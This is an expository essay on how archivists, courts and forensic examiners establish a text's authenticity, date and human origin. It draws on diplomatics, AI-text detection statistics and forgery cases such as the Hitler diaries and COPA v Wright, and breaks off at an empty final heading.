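# Establishing the authenticity, date and human origin of text

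## Authenticity, date and human origin are separate claims

Text authentication means establishing whether a document is what it purports to be, when it was created, and who or what composed it. Historians and archivists have done this for centuries with charters, letters and wills, and courts do it whenever the parties dispute a document. Because language models produce fluent prose at almost no cost, teachers, editors and the companies that buy text to train AI systems now do it too. Examiners now also ask whether a person wrote the text at all, which earlier examiners had no reason to ask.

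Suppose a broker offers one of those companies an undated essay on beekeeping and says a retired schoolteacher wrote it in 2015. The company wants human prose, and it has to find out whether the essay really comes from that teacher, whether it existed in 2015, and whether a person composed the wording. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The teacher may have generated the essay with a chatbot last month and put her own name on it, in which case the source is right but the date is wrong and a machine produced the wording. Or the broker's cousin may have written the whole essay in 2015 and put the teacher's name on it, in which case it is a forgery, but the date is right and a person wrote it. A letter that a director signed and sent last Tuesday is genuine and correctly dated even if a model drafted all of it.

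### Authenticity, integrity and provenance

InterPARES Trust, an international research project on digital records, gives the standard archival definition in its glossary entry *authenticity*. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust* divides the assessment into identity (whether the purported author wrote the record) and integrity (whether anyone has altered it since and, if so, whether the alteration changed its essential character). Integrity alone is a weak property, since it means only that a document has not changed since a given moment, which can also be true of a century-old forgery.

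The word "written" can also refer to separate roles, which archivists distinguished long before chatbots. MacNeil distinguishes the author, the writer and the addressee of a record, though one person may fill several of these roles. The author is whoever has the authority to issue the record, or the person in whose name it is issued. A minister is therefore the author of a letter that a clerk composed. If a language model composed the letter instead, it would no longer have a human origin but would be just as authentic, because authenticity concerns the minister rather than whoever composed the text.

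Truth is a different matter again. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, separates three kinds of authenticity and calls them "totally independent of one another". A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it. It is diplomatically authentic if its form follows the practice of its stated time and place and the competent person signed it. Historical authenticity requires that the content be true. Her best illustration is a type of medieval forgery. Landholders and others whose documents had burned, or had vanished in a war, compiled new ones with the same information and counterfeit seals. These replacements are false in law and in form, yet what they record is true. An official certificate with a wrong fact in it is the reverse case. (Duranti keeps the word "genuine" for a document that truly is what it purports to be; InterPARES puts that into "authentic", and the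 two words are interchangeable from here on.)

Provenance is the record of where a text came from and what has happened to it since. It is evidence rather than a property of the text, so it can bear on all the claims at once. For the beekeeping essay, it might consist of the teacher's old laptop, a 2015 email with the file attached, and the broker's purchase agreement. The email would be more useful to the buyer than the agreement because it is evidence of the date as well as the source.

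### What counts as written by a person

A text is of human origin if a person, not a model, composed its wording. This definition is hard to apply to a text that a person and a model took turns editing. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of what detection software is supposed to detect. One survey they quote counts any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a letter that a person wrote and then corrected with a spell-checker.

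Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that authorship involves several separate questions: who supplied the ideas, who settled the structure, who produced the words, and who revised them. In his notation, Z is the full history of a document's production and X is the finished text. Anyone who labels texts "human" or "AI" applies some rule g that reduces the history to a label, Y = g(Z). A classifier then estimates Y from X. Even a very accurate classifier can be useless to a buyer who defines "AI-written" differently from g.

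Schnell's own article is an example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures, suggested literature and generated portions of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections, then had a second model polish some of the language. He can say who wrote the paper because he kept track of these contributions, but he cannot say it "with one bit", meaning a single yes-or-no answer.

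Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four grades and define each by how the text came about:

- human-written, with no model involved;
- low AI involvement, where a model corrects or polishes the surface of a human text;
- high AI involvement, where a model reorganises and re-expresses a human draft or a set of facts but keeps the factual content;
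- fully AI-generated, where a person gives only a topic or direction.

This is an improvement on yes or no, and it still leaves the common grey cases in awkward places.

AI proofreading is the easiest case. Zhao and colleagues would credit the content of a lightly polished text to the human. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) on the EU rule that providers must mark synthetic text exempt grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that certifies books as "Human Authored", accepts word-level spelling and grammar tools. But the agreement ends somewhere between correcting words and rewriting sentences. The Guild disqualifies a manuscript if the writer used AI to rewrite full sentences, while Zhao and colleagues' "low" grade includes texts in which a model made small changes sentence by sentence.

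There is no settled answer on whether a machine translation of a person's writing counts as human text. The law firm Covington, summarising the draft guidelines of May 2026, listed AI translation among the substantive changes that require marking. Ten weeks later, the European Commission's final text listed it among the exempt minor alterations. Both positions are defensible, because a machine translation expresses a person's thoughts in a model's words. If human origin is defined by wording, only the original qualifies. A seller of training data would do best to supply the original as well as the translation.

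An AI draft that a person has rewritten fits none of the four grades, since the middle two both begin with human material. The European Commission counts content as synthetic even when human-created material is mixed in. The wording test doesn't settle the matter either, because some of the model's sentences usually survive and there is no natural percentage at which to draw a line. The only accurate label here is a short history ("a model drafted, a person rewrote"), kept separate from the claim of human origin. Readers can't reliably infer that history from the finished text. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) reports that partly edited versions can be harder to classify than either the human original or the heavily edited end state. A single label for a whole text also doesn't show which passages the model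 wrote or changed, and *MixDetect* (2026) aims to identify them with word-level estimates.

Labels made for one purpose often work poorly for another. Zhao and colleagues test how well detectors withstand paraphrasing by running AI-assisted texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and keeping each text's original grade. An essay that a person wrote and a model lightly polished is therefore still graded "low" after DIPPER has reworded it throughout. This convention is reasonable for testing robustness but wrong for someone paying for human wording.

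### Earliest and latest possible dates

Archaeologists have clear terms for dating things that carry no date. If a coin of 1915 lies at the bottom of a pit, someone dug the pit in 1915 or later. The coin gives only the earliest possible date, and the Great Yarmouth Archaeological Map's *Terminus post quem* points out that the pit could as well date from 1960. When a deposit holds several objects, the youngest one sets the earliest possible date. Other evidence can give a latest possible date. The Buckinghamshire Heritage Portal's *Terminus Ante Quem* gives the example of a well that appears on a map of 1581 and so must have been dug by then.

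A text cannot be older than the typeface and words it uses or the products and events it mentions, so the known date of any of these sets an earliest date for the text. If a beekeeping essay said to date from 2015 mentions a hive sensor that first went on sale in 2018, the 2015 date is wrong, however well everything else fits. An essay with no anachronisms may come from 2015, but a careful forger could also have written it yesterday. Old paper and old-fashioned spelling don't prove that a text is old either, because both can be used long after they were new.

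When an examiner finds several earliest and several latest possible dates for a text, the true date lies between the latest of the earliest dates and the earliest of the latest dates. A claimed date outside that range is false, but one inside it is only possible. If the buyer requires that a text existed before some cut-off, the examiner needs a latest possible date at or before the cut-off, which no amount of period detail can establish. The evidence has to come from a securely dated source outside the text, such as a web archive's capture or a printed book that quotes it. Such a source establishes a latest possible date only for the version captured or the passage quoted.

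Proof that a text existed before any machine could have composed it is also proof that a person composed it, so the buyer needs no further test of human origin. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which many people would choose as the cut-off, is somewhat late. Geng and Poibeau recall that by 2019 researchers were already building tools to detect the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and that readers already had some trouble recognising it. A strict buyer would choose an earlier year, unless a small amount of machine text was acceptable. If a text was written after the cut-off, proving its date doesn't establish whether a person or a machine wrote it.

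### How much a test result is worth

Most evidence about origin is less decisive than an anachronism. It favors one explanation over another, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. This ratio is the probability of a finding if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

A test that flags 95% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones has a false positive rate of 1%. A flag is 95 times as probable for an AI text as for a human one, so its likelihood ratio is 95. Even so, many flags can be wrong when few of the texts are AI-written. If 20 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the test flags 19 of them and about 10 of the 980 human essays. About two in three of the 29 flags are right, and a teacher who acted on all of them would accuse ten innocent people. Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the test, the odds that an essay is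 AI-written are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 95 gives the odds for a flagged essay, which are 95 to 49, or a little under 2 to 1.

How often a flag is correct depends on the base rate, the share of texts in the pile that are AI-written. If half of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the same test flags 475 of them and 5 human ones, so 99 in 100 flags are correct. If only two essays are AI-written, about one flag in six is correct. Schnell adds that the percentage a detector displays may be an estimate of the share of AI-like sentences, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text.

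A buyer of human text cares more about the essays that pass the filter. If 20 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, one of them passes, along with 970 human essays. If 500 are AI-written, 25 pass, along with 495 human essays, so nearly 5% of what the buyer keeps is machine-written. The same filter therefore lets in more AI text as AI text becomes more common.

Likelihood ratios from separate findings can be multiplied only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis, and findings from similar tests rarely are. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native speakers of English. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the detectors had erred independently at such rates, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three of the same essays at most, but all seven flagged 18. A second detector that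 reacts to the same feature of the prose adds much less evidence than its own likelihood ratio suggests.

Even a very high ratio applies only to the hypotheses compared. Schnell points out that each step requires new evidence when moving from "this resembles model output" to "a model produced it", then to "this student used a model" and "this student broke the rules".

### Hashes, signatures and tokens

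A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma changes the hash, so anyone who kept the old value can check whether the file is still the same. A match shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but it gives no date unless an outside party can show when the hash was recorded.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret number, the private key, can produce, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that a file was signed with a particular key. It doesn't show that the key belongs to the schoolteacher, or that she wrote the text she signed. If she signed a chatbot's essay, the signature would still pass the check.

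Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each token it could write next, picks one, and repeats. Much detection software looks for traces of those probabilities in the finished text. A watermark in AI text is a pattern that the model's operator introduces by shifting which tokens the model picks.

For most of history nobody asked for proof of human origin, because a competent essay was proof enough that someone had composed it. That is no longer true now that machines can write fluently. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, describes readers who run articles through detectors and post the percentages to shame the writers, and writers who plant typos in their own work to look human. Better evidence exists. Some is in the document's form, its ink and paper, or its language. Some, such as watermarks,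 depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The rest comes from records that people keep outside the text: custody files, signed provenance data, timestamps, web archives, and drafts or supervision notes from the writing itself. Archivists have relied on form and custody the longest.

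## How archivists judge a record by its form and custody

According to Duranti, it was a widely accepted legal principle in the ancient world that a document became authentic by being preserved in a temple, treasury, public office or archive. Eventually people began bringing forgeries to records offices so that these too would count as authentic. Justinian's code in the sixth century, and later several papal decretals, introduced practical rules for recognising forgeries, but the rules covered only documents that the imperial and papal offices of the day produced. They did not help with charters supposed to be centuries old, which were the ones rulers and churches used to support their claims.

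### From the Donation of Constantine to Mabillon's rules

The Donation of Constantine is a famous forgery in which the fourth-century emperor supposedly gave Pope Sylvester authority over Rome and the western half of the empire. In 1440 the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla showed that it was forged, largely from its wording. The text lists "satraps" among the Roman dignitaries, a title that Roman officials of the period did not hold. It also ranks Constantinople among the great bishoprics, although Constantine had not yet founded the city when he supposedly made the gift, so the text must have been written later than it claims.

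Valla had exposed a single document, but Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine, gave scholars a general method for testing charters. He developed it to defend his order's archives. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Van Papenbroeck declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery (wrongly, in Duranti's account). This cast doubt on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Mabillon replied in 1681 with *De Re Diplomatica*, in which he sorted about 200 documents into broad categories and examined their material, ink, script, language, punctuation, formulas, seals and office notes. Diplomatics, the study of a document's form and how it came into being, takes its name from that book.

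The method depends on comparison, because an examiner can call a seal or a closing formula wrong for its date only if she knows what the same office normally did. She also needs to know something about how offices worked. In the nineteenth century, Julius Ficker noticed that the dates on some documents did not fit the places where they were issued. He concluded that a legal act and the writing of the document about it could happen at different times, so such a mismatch does not prove forgery.

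### How an examination proceeds

Suppose an archivist has to judge a 1987 letter in which a city's water department permits a farmer to draw water from a canal. She can start with its physical form, which includes the paper, typeface, layout, stamps and handwritten additions. Paper is weaker evidence than parchment used to be. Duranti notes that paper lost much of its value for dating and attribution once manufacturers supplied the same stock to many offices. Duranti also counts software as part of a document's "script", since it determines the layout and can hold information about where a file came from.

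Archivists next examine the intellectual form, which is how the author arranged the content. Diplomatists divide a document into an opening that identifies the people, date and subject, a central text that contains the action, and a close that contains the signatures or other means of validation. Medieval scribes usually put the date at the end, while modern offices put it at the top. If every other permit from a department cites a by-law in its first sentence and the one under examination doesn't, the archivist has to explain the difference.

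She then identifies the persons involved and checks whether each was competent to act. A digital record has an author, a writer and an addressee. It also has an originator, the person whose account generated or sent it, and a creator, the person or body whose records include it. A permit from the right department can still be false if the official named on it had no power to grant it.

Handwritten and stamped additions to a document are evidence of the procedure it went through. A registration number, for example, is added when the document is completed. Initials, hearing dates and notes that another office has received a copy are added as it is handled. The records office adds its own annotations, including a classification number and a date of receipt. Duranti considers these annotations the most revealing physical feature of a modern document, because they show how it was formed, what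 transaction it belonged to and who has kept it.

The annotations also lead to other records. Archivists call a record's relationship to others from the same activity its "archival bond". A genuine permit should have an application in the incoming register, a fee in the ledger and a copy in the outgoing file. This makes forgery much harder, because the forger must also plant or alter entries in books that other people keep. Finally, the archivist asks who has held the letter since 1987 and whether anyone had the opportunity to replace it.

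These methods work best on administrative records. Duranti (2004) recalls extending diplomatics to contemporary records between 1989 and 1992, assuming that its principles could also guide the design of digital systems. But she limited her theory to documents from practical administrative activity, because people don't follow strict rules in private writing, and the form of a personal message may reveal little about it. The schoolteacher's beekeeping essay, for example, has no registry number or required opening. Even for official documents, form alone is weak evidence against a forger with good models to copy, while links to other records and the custody history are harder to fake. Medieval clerks had books of model documents, and a chatbot can imitate a department's house style from a few samples.

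### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Archivists divide a record's trustworthiness into reliability, accuracy and authenticity. A record is reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, which depends on who made it, how complete it is and how well the organisation controlled the way it was made. It is accurate if its contents are correct and precise. It is authentic if it is still the record it purports to be, which depends on its identity and integrity. A nurse who fills in a temperature chart at the bedside, as hospital procedure requires, makes a reliable record. If she misreads the thermometer, that entry is inaccurate. If someone replaces the page a year later, the new page is not authentic, even if it corrects her mistake.

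As with the minister's letter, none of the three qualities depends on a person having composed the wording.

### Why archivists presume authenticity

Archivists rarely examine records one by one. According to InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002), archival theory and law both presume that records are authentic if their creator relies on them in the ordinary course of business. An office that falsified its own files would soon be unable to work. The clerk who files a permit is also not trying to persuade a historian forty years later. Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, calls records by-products of activity and impartial with respect to the questions people will later use them to answer. Unbroken custody extends the presumption over time, since each holder is a known party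 with a duty to preserve the records.

If the farmer forged his permit, and the water department filed it and supplied him with water for ten years because of it, the permit is a forgery by the standards of diplomatics. Duranti explains that in archival terms it is authentic with respect to the department, because the department trusted it and acted on it. A historian of the department needs that record, but the word "authentic" could badly mislead a person who wants to know who wrote the permit.

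Digital records weaken the presumption because they don't stay as their creator made them. A computer stores an email's header, message and attachments separately and assembles a new copy whenever someone opens it. Offices also convert files as software changes. InterPARES therefore requires evidence about how the creator kept the records:

- each record carries its identifying details, including the names of the persons involved, the dates, the matter and its link to related records;
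- the creator controls who may create, change, move or destroy records;
- procedures guard against loss, corruption and obsolete technology;
- the creator has fixed the form of each type of document, decided who authenticates which records, and identified the official copy where several exist;
- the necessary documentation goes with the records when they leave the live system.

The more of these requirements the creator meets, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption of authenticity. Once the archive has taken over the records, however, it must meet every requirement before it can certify its copies. It has to maintain unbroken custody, document each reproduction, and describe the changes the records have undergone.

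If the presumption of authenticity is weak, the archivist has to verify the records individually. She may compare them with backup tapes or copies held elsewhere, look for them in registers of incoming and outgoing mail, study audit trails, commission forensic analysis or take testimony from a trusted third party. This may often be necessary, because InterPARES found in its case studies that systems captured identifying details with very little consistency, and many systems did not capture the links between records at all.

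The archival idea of integrity is also looser than a hash check. InterPARES treats a record as intact if the message it is meant to communicate is unaltered, even if the underlying bits have changed. A plain-text copy of an email can qualify if it shows the sender, recipients, date and content, whereas a map must keep its colours. Archives can therefore convert records to new formats, but conversion invalidates a digital signature, because the signature protects the exact bits. Duranti recommends that the recipient verify the signature on arrival, record the result and then detach the signature. Later users cannot repeat the check and have to trust the archive's note that it was done.

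### Age and custody in American courts

American courts have made this trust in old, well-kept records a rule of evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(8) (U.S. Code, 2011), a party can authenticate a document or stored data by showing that its condition raises no suspicion, that it was in a place where it would likely be if authentic, and that it is at least 20 years old. In *United States v. Firishchak* (2006), cited in vLex's *Ancient Documents*, an expert authenticated Second World War documents this way. He testified to their age, found nothing suspicious about them, and said one would expect to find them in the state regional archive that held them.

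The older common-law rule required a document to be 30 years old. In their note beside the U.S. Code's *Rule 902*, the drafters explain that the reduction to 20 came with a shift in emphasis, from the likelihood that witnesses were no longer available to the unlikelihood that a fraud would still be viable after so long. Few people forge a document now to profit from it in 20 years. But this argument assumes that the 20 years have passed, and a backdated file can be a day old. The drafters saw part of this problem when they extended the rule to electronic data, writing that custody or the place of discovery matters more for such data because appearance matters less.

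Authenticating a document doesn't make its contents admissible as proof that they are true. They may still be hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Rule 803(16) used to exempt statements in any authenticated document at least 20 years old. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2016) called the reasoning behind this exemption questionable, since a document "does not magically become reliable enough" when it reaches a certain age. The committee feared that the exemption would soon let in vast quantities of unreliable emails and other electronic files as they turned 20 years old.

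The committee first proposed to abolish the hearsay exception for ancient documents. *Ancient Documents, Hearsay and Upcoming Changes*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that lawyers in environmental, toxic-exposure and child sexual abuse cases objected that old documents were often the only proof of what an institution had known, and that eight US senators also sent negative comments. The committee compromised on a fixed date, and since 1 December 2017 the exception has covered only documents prepared before 1 January 1998. On the day the change took effect, the old rule would have covered documents from 1 December 1997 or earlier, so the new cutoff kept all of these within the exception and excluded nearly all later ones.

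The danger was more predicted than observed. *Amending the Ancient Documents Hearsay Exception* describes it as a theoretical possibility, and The Sedona Conference cites law professor Daniel Capra's count of fewer than 100 reported cases in which courts had admitted documents under the exception.

This is a working precedent for a legal cut-off date, and the notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* cover several issues that a cut-off for human text would also raise. A statement is dated by when someone recorded it, so a later scan of a 1995 letter still counts as 1995. Anything added to the text after the cut-off falls outside the exception. Later documents are not presumed unreliable, but the party offering them must justify their use in another way, such as with specific evidence of reliability. The committee decided against exempting paper documents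 because people print digital files and scan paper ones. A buyer of human text would have the same problem, since anyone can print a chatbot's essay or copy it out by hand. The committee also acknowledged that its cut-off date was somewhat arbitrary.

The precedent is limited, however. Rule 803(16) applies only to documents whose authenticity a party has already established, and a cut-off for training data would likewise need separate proof of date. The change also left Rule 901(b)(8) alone, so its age threshold is still 20 years rather than a fixed date. The first documents written with ChatGPT will reach that age in late 2042. A chatbot's memo found where such a memo would normally be kept could then be correctly authenticated as an ancient document, because the rule does not concern who composed the wording.

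### Recording what AI has done to a collection

Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what archives should do now that a model may have created or altered any item they receive. They wrote this February white paper for the C2PA for G+LAM group, a network led by the Library of Congress for government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. In one example, a librarian receives an author's chatbot transcripts as evidence of the creative process and must decide how to document them. Murray and Sternfeld want institutions to protect provenance when someone creates an item, whenever anyone alters it (with or without AI), and when a reader gets access to it.

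Murray and Sternfeld's most useful observation is that an archive's description of an item, even a correct one, often disappears once someone copies the item to another platform. They see C2PA, the standard for signed provenance records, as an extension of archival practice that could help. A repository could attach a signed statement that a file is an access copy, or that staff processed it with AI under a documented policy. This wouldn't prevent anyone from altering the file, and it wouldn't make the contents true. Readers might also mistake an automatic label for an endorsement, and details such as a creator's name and location could endanger people.

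The white paper calls for research, partnerships, pressure on industry for open standards, and quick publication of results, including failures. It is a programme for the profession and does not test whether signed records would keep altered material out of collections. It states that it was not intended to offer concrete tools.

InterPARES researchers are working on ways to document how records are created and processed. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) uses "paradata" for information about the procedures and tools that create or process records, and about the people who use them. Metadata describes a record so that people can find and interpret it, whereas paradata would identify the model and its version, its training data and measured performance, the logs of its operation, and the policy under which staff used it. This would fill a gap in the evidence for human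 origin. The 2002 requirements ask for the name of a record's writer but define the writer as the person with the authority to articulate its content, so a clerk who pasted in a chatbot's letter would still appear as its writer.

Collecting paradata is harder when no single body runs the system. In a case study at Carleton University in Canada, researchers examined a "digital twin", a virtual model of campus buildings that sensors keep up to date. They found many connected systems with separate owners and no overall governance structure, and it was unclear who should preserve the records.

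### What happened before the record arrived

Custody is evidence only of what happened to a record after it entered custody. The people who took forgeries to Roman records offices exploited this. Duranti makes the same point about blockchains, shared ledgers that can hold the hashes of records, because someone could have registered a forgery there. Similarly, if a donor gives an archive a memoir under her own name in 2026, a century of perfect preservation won't show whether she or a chatbot wrote it.

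Archivists reply that control should begin before the transfer. InterPARES describes a "chain of preservation" that covers a record's whole life, starting with its creation, but concedes that such controls work only within a system. Duranti (2002) accepts that authenticity is therefore a characteristic only of electronic records whose creation and upkeep met set requirements, and that archivists have to verify the rest.

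This approach works well for a ministry or a hospital, which has access rules, audit trails and matching records in other offices, but poorly for a private writer, who has none of these on her laptop. It also mainly concerns who was responsible for a record and whether anyone changed it. An audit trail can show that a clerk saved a letter at 3:10 p.m. without showing whether he typed it or pasted it from a chatbot.

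Custody is much stronger as evidence of date. If an archive took in an essay in 2015 and has kept it unaltered, the essay existed in 2015, whatever its donor said about it, and a chatbot is very unlikely to have written it that early. But the entry in the accession register has to be specific enough to show that the archive received that essay. An item-level list or a hash recorded at the time is enough, but an entry for "twelve boxes of correspondence" is not.

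A buyer must also check that the archive supplies the old wording and not a recently processed version. Archives are adopting AI for transcription and description, and Duranti mentions tools that could rewrite offensive language in century-old Canadian inventories for public use while leaving the originals intact. Someone who bought the public version as text from the 1920s would get some sentences partly written by AI.

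## Court cases and exposed forgeries: how false dates were found

When a document has no reliable custody history, examiners look for something in it that did not exist on its stated date. In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had bought Adolf Hitler's diaries. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written all of the roughly 60 volumes himself. Handwriting experts hired by *Stern* had compared some pages with other samples of Hitler's writing and reported a match, but Kujau had forged some of those samples too. The German Federal Archives then sent volumes to government laboratories. Within two weeks of the announcement, the laboratories had found a paper whitener that manufacturers did not use until after the war, and polyester in the bindings. Chemical tests of the ink also indicated a postwar date. The handwriting comparison failed because it depended on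 the samples being genuine, while the whitener could be dated without any sample of Hitler's writing.

Digital files can contain many more datable materials than a bound diary, and one English case shows in unusual detail how examiners use them.

### The documents in *COPA v Wright*

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who published its design in the Bitcoin White Paper on 31 October 2008. Wright once planned to prove his claim with a digital signature linked to one of the earliest Bitcoin records, but he never gave a proper one in public and turned to documents instead. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, took him to the High Court of England and Wales. The judge gave his decision in May 2024 (Mellor, 2024, *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Trial*). *All wrong for Wright*, a summary by the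 law firm Simkins, reports that the judge found the evidence that Wright was not Satoshi "overwhelming".

The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), a 150-page appendix, goes through the disputed documents and upholds every allegation of forgery. Most of the analysis came from COPA's forensic expert, Mr Madden. He wrote a first report of about 970 pages and then five more reports, according to *Service of Madden1, and further applications*, a chapter of the main judgment. Wright's own experts often agreed with Madden.

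### The 2007 "time capsule"

COPA served Madden's first report on 1 September 2023. Wright then said he had just discovered a drive with an image (a complete copy) of a computer he had used at the accounting firm BDO. He said the image dated from 31 October 2007 and that he had not edited its contents since. If that were true, its notes and drafts on Bitcoin-like ideas would have been a year older than the White Paper.

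The image began as a genuine copy of a computer last shut down in July 2007. That computer ran Windows XP, which does not keep a certain kind of transaction log, but the image contained such logs, and they recorded edits on 17 September 2023. Whoever made the edits had set the computer's clock back to 31 October 2007 so that the added files showed a plausible date. But Windows labels files with an identifier for the user account that created them. More than 165,000 files, over 99% of the user documents, had the original account's identifier. The 71 added documents had a different one, and they included all the newly discovered documents that supported Wright's claim.

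Madden also recovered deleted drafts from the drive and compared them with the versions Wright had handed over, which let him trace how anachronisms had been removed. "The original Bitcoin White Paper" had become "the proposed Timecoin system", a mention of the Data Protection Act 2018 had become "data protection law globally", and the year of a 2016 article had become a question mark.

Wright accepted that files had changed in September 2023 but blamed a hack by a former associate. The High Court rejected this. There was no evidence of a hack, and Wright had earlier said that he alone had handled the drive that month and that encryption hid its contents from everyone else. A hacker would also have had to guess which files Wright would rely on in court.

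### The LaTeX files

Wright also produced what he said was the White Paper's source code in LaTeX, a system that turns text typed with formatting commands into a PDF. He argued that having this code was itself evidence of authorship. But the experts on both sides agreed that Satoshi had made the paper with OpenOffice 2.4, an ordinary word processor. Wright's files also relied on 14 software packages that nobody could have used in 2009. He could not simply remove them, because they made the output resemble the White Paper.

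He answered that he had used a different LaTeX program, that he had since changed the files while demonstrating them to his lawyers, and that the odd code was a "digital watermark". COPA's LaTeX expert, Mr Rosendahl, testified that writing the necessary software in 2008 would have taken months and only a few people in the world could have done it. Producing the whole paper in OpenOffice, including the diagrams, was about a day's work.

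The editing history was even more damaging. Wright kept the files on Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor that recorded every edit, although he had claimed that no metadata existed for them. The history showed that he created the main file as a blank document on 19 November 2023 and edited it at least 211 times by 1 December. Lawyers for a group of Bitcoin developers turned the history into an animation that let the court watch him fix the spacing line by line.

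The judge concluded that Wright had learned the dangers of metadata from Madden's first report and had therefore switched to kinds of file that hold little or none. This nearly worked, since those files contained much less for an examiner to find. It failed partly because a company Wright did not control had kept a log.

### A law dissertation proposal and a coffee-stained printout

A Word file containing a proposal for Wright's master's dissertation in law carried dates from June to October 2007, and some of its wording was close to the White Paper's. The file contained a hidden timestamp of 18 August 2019 from Grammarly, a proofreading program. It also referred to the fonts Calibri Light and Nirmala UI, whose designers gave evidence that they had not yet thought of either font in 2007.

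Wright said that employees had opened the old file years later on a shared computer system, which had inserted these traces without anyone editing the text. Honest people's files can pick up similar traces. If the schoolteacher corrected a comma in her 2015 beekeeping essay in 2024 and saved it, the file could pick up traces of 2024 software. But saving the file would also update its last-modified date, and the date on Wright's file was still in 2007. Experts from both sides said that only a user action that changed that date could have added the traces, so someone must have backdated the file.

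His explanation had other problems. A shared template would have put the same Grammarly timestamp into every document, but Madden found many different ones. Wright had also posted a copy of the proposal online to support his claim to be Satoshi, about two hours after the Grammarly timestamp. The finished dissertation, at over 19,000 words, contained none of the ideas that made the proposal look like a precursor to Bitcoin.

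Wright relied on a stapled printout of the White Paper with coffee stains, handwritten notes and his own name at the top. He dated it to 3 October 2008, four weeks before the paper came out. A printout has no metadata, but Madden traced this one through a typing error in its title, which read "Peer-toPeer", without the second hyphen. The only other document Wright had disclosed with that mistake was a PDF, and its hidden editing marks showed that it was from 2019 or later. A photograph of the printout from 4 September 2019 and a scan made six days later showed the same coffee stain, but the scan had more handwriting.

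Wright admitted adding some of the notes in 2019. He said that the printout and the PDF both came from earlier LaTeX versions, which he had not kept. That explanation depended on the LaTeX story, which the court had already rejected. His lawyers did not challenge Madden's comparison of the two documents. The notes included a question to a man named Stefan Matthews about whether his company would use the system. This matched Wright and Matthews' account since 2015 that Matthews had received a copy in 2008. The judge accepted COPA's case that the stains and notes were meant to support that account.

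### Text from ChatGPT

One set of files included an article under Satoshi's name dated 15 September 2007, and COPA alleged that ChatGPT had written its content. Madden had recovered a deleted draft of one part, which began "Certainly, here's the LaTeX code for Section 7" and ended with a short description of the section. Chatbots put remarks like these before and after the text a user asks for. The version Wright disclosed did not have the remarks but still had the code between them. Wright replied that ChatGPT had copied his work.

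The High Court upheld the allegation that these files were forgeries, but only through its general findings that COPA had proved every allegation and that Madden's evidence was compelling. The appendix has no separate conclusion on these files or on whether ChatGPT wrote them, so citing the case as a detailed ruling on AI authorship would overstate what the court decided.

Evidence that a machine wrote the text was used here to disprove its date. ChatGPT did not exist in 2007, so its output could not have existed then either. Madden compared the draft's structure and length with ChatGPT's usual answers, but the leftover remarks were much stronger evidence than the style. Anyone who deletes such remarks before saving the text removes that evidence.

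### How firm an earliest date has to be

A font or program proves that a document was backdated only if the writer could not have had it by the stated date. In 2017, Pakistani investigators were looking into London flats linked to the family of the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. His daughter Maryam had submitted trust deeds dated February 2006 and set in Calibri, a font that Microsoft released to the public in January 2007. The British document examiner Robert Radley reported the mismatch but conceded under cross-examination that pre-release versions had existed earlier. The deeds were unlikely to have been prepared with pre-release software, so the font was still good evidence of backdating, but it was not proof. An accountability court convicted Maryam in 2018, and the Islamabad High Court overturned the conviction in 2022.

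Wright tried a similar defence. One of his Word files was dated June 2007 but came from a version of Word that Microsoft released that September. He said, without offering evidence, that he had received it early as a member of Microsoft's developer network. For some other items, COPA ruled out early access by going to the people who had made the software. Wright had produced program code, supposedly from October 2007, that used a time-keeping library called "chrono". Its developer testified that in January 2008 the library did not yet exist, even on his own computer. A supposed draft of the White Paper carried the dates 8 and 9 March 2008, but the build of OpenOffice that produced it was not in development until after 14 March.

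If nobody can say when a design was in use, an examiner can build a reference collection. Wright had a printout from JSTOR, an online library of journals, of an article about a Japanese philosopher named Nakamoto. Its download date was 5 January 2008. Madden gathered more than 180 other JSTOR downloads and found that the footer had gone through seven designs in ten years. The one on Wright's copy was in use only from March 2013 to March 2016. Mabillon compared charters in much the same way, although he could not find out the exact days on which an office changed its practices.

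### Why one mistake is enough

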